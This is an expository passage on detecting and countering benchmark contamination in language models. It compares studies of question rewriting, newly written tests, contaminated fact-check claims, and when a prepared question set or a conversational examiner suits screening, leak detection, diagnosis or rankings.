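The most thorough comparison of rewriting methods is *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025). They used three detection methods to check that ten models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, had not already been trained on five benchmarks. Then they deliberately leaked the benchmarks to the models in two ways. For the mild leak, they mixed the test with 20,000 other examples and trained on everything once, and for the intensive leak, they trained on the test alone three times.

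They judged each of 20 rewriting strategies on two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after the leak.

Both measures compare results question by question, because equal averages can be misleading. Suppose a clean model gets only questions 1 and 2 right on a five-question test, and only questions 4 and 5 right on the rewritten version. It scores 40% both times, but only question 3 has the same result on both versions, so fidelity is 0.2.

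No strategy resisted leaks significantly better than the unchanged test on all the benchmarks where it could be used and also kept high fidelity. These are some of the results for MMLU after the intensive leak:

| Version of the test | Fidelity | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Typing errors added | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Options shuffled | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Zhu and colleagues' combined method | 0.69 | 0.89 |
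| New questions that require analysis | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Small changes to the benchmark questions do almost nothing to counter the leak, and large ones produce a different test. If a clean model scores 60% on two unrelated tests, its results will match on 52% of the questions by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so a fidelity of 0.67 is not very far above chance.

Some of the lost fidelity comes from changes to what the questions ask. "At what age can you vote?" became a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another question asked for the products of a simple chemical reaction, but became a comparison with other reactions of the same kind.

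But a low fidelity score doesn't necessarily make the new test bad, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A clean model may know what happens in fresh water and fail on brine, which is why the brine question is useful. Fidelity matters much less for finding out whether a model understands buoyancy than for repairing an MMLU score.

### Why new questions can still be familiar

Writing a new test avoids the problem of rewriting but is expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 expert questions in the GPQA benchmark cost over $120,000. That is about $270 per question, nearly the cost of ten of the original *KIEval* examinations.

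A recent date also doesn't guarantee that the content is new. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in the last three months of 2025. Each model wrote a fact-check of every claim from memory, and the study compared the evidence it gave with that in the professional article. Depending on the model, 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims counted as potentially contaminated on all three measures of similarity. The figure was 23% even for GPT-4o mini, whose training data end in October 2023.

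Some of these claims repeated old news. One, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. A model could judge others by combining old facts. For example, it can reject the claim that Barron Trump announced a Senate run for 2028 if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

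The models did better on familiar claims than on unfamiliar ones, by up to 11.34 points on a score that gives each type of verdict equal weight. Gemini 3.0 Flash led on familiar claims, and GPT-5.2 led on unfamiliar ones. But the set of familiar claims differed for each model, so these rankings compare results on partly different questions. On the 154 claims unfamiliar to all six models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first.

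Whether this counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. He et al. wanted to measure how well models find evidence on the web, and a model that already knows the evidence can skip the search. But in a test of understanding, combining a birth year with an age limit is a valid, if easy, application of knowledge.

Private questions have the same weakness, as Angulo and colleagues argue. They also don't stay entirely secret if the candidate runs on its developer's computers, because the testers have to send the questions there.

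### What does a follow-up question add?

The answer to a single altered question can have several explanations. If a candidate says that the water level stays the same in brine, it may be reciting the old answer, may have failed to account for the word "brine", or may be applying a false rule about floating bodies. Asking how many millilitres the cube displaces helps to separate these cases. A follow-up is also useful after a correct answer, because the candidate may have memorised the brine puzzle too.

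A prepared series of questions about brine, the two volumes and the pebble can do much of this without an examiner. But only an examiner can respond to an unexpected explanation, such as that the level stays the same because ice and water are the same substance.

No study seems to have compared conversation with an examiner and altered questions on the same leaked models. Yu and colleagues compared *KIEval* with detection based on probabilities and with fixed questions marked by a model, but not with altered questions. Kim and colleagues gave their leaked models rewritten questions without any follow-ups. Cao and colleagues compared several kinds of altered test, and Sun and colleagues compared 20, but none included a conversation.

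Researchers could test whether the conversation is needed by taking copies of a model trained with and without the leaked benchmark and giving them one altered question per seed, then five prepared questions, and then a five-round conversation. If the five prepared questions separate recall from understanding as well as the conversation does, the conversation isn't worth its price for that purpose.

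### Which check suits which purpose?

For screening many models, a prepared set of new questions on the same subjects is probably the best start. It costs little more than running the candidates and doesn't require access to their output probabilities. The screen flags a model that scores much higher on the old test than other models with similar scores on the new one. If 10 of 100 models have a serious leak, and the screen catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will flag about 8 models with leaks and 4 or 5 clean ones, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a leak.

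Testers who suspect that one model has seen a benchmark need direct evidence of the leak. The cheapest check is to give the model the start of the benchmark and see whether it continues with the next questions in order, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did. If it doesn't, testers may be able to detect the leak from the model's probabilities, provided they have access to them and to closely matched questions that the model can't have seen. An examiner is a poor tool for detecting a leak, because a model can do badly in conversation for many other reasons. It is useful after a leak has been found, for testing what the model can do without the stored answers.

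The strongest case for using an examiner is diagnosis. A developer who wants to know why a model fails questions about buoyancy needs to see its reasoning and test different explanations, and a few conversations may be enough. The developer can read those transcripts in full, so the examiner's errors do less harm. Once a pattern appears, a prepared set of questions can show how common it is.

A published ranking needs the same questions for every model, a checked answer key and enough questions to separate close scores. A prepared test provides all of these more cheaply than an examiner, though its makers have to replace it regularly. An examiner could still interview the few models at the top, with the transcripts published and the interview scores listed separately from the ranking.
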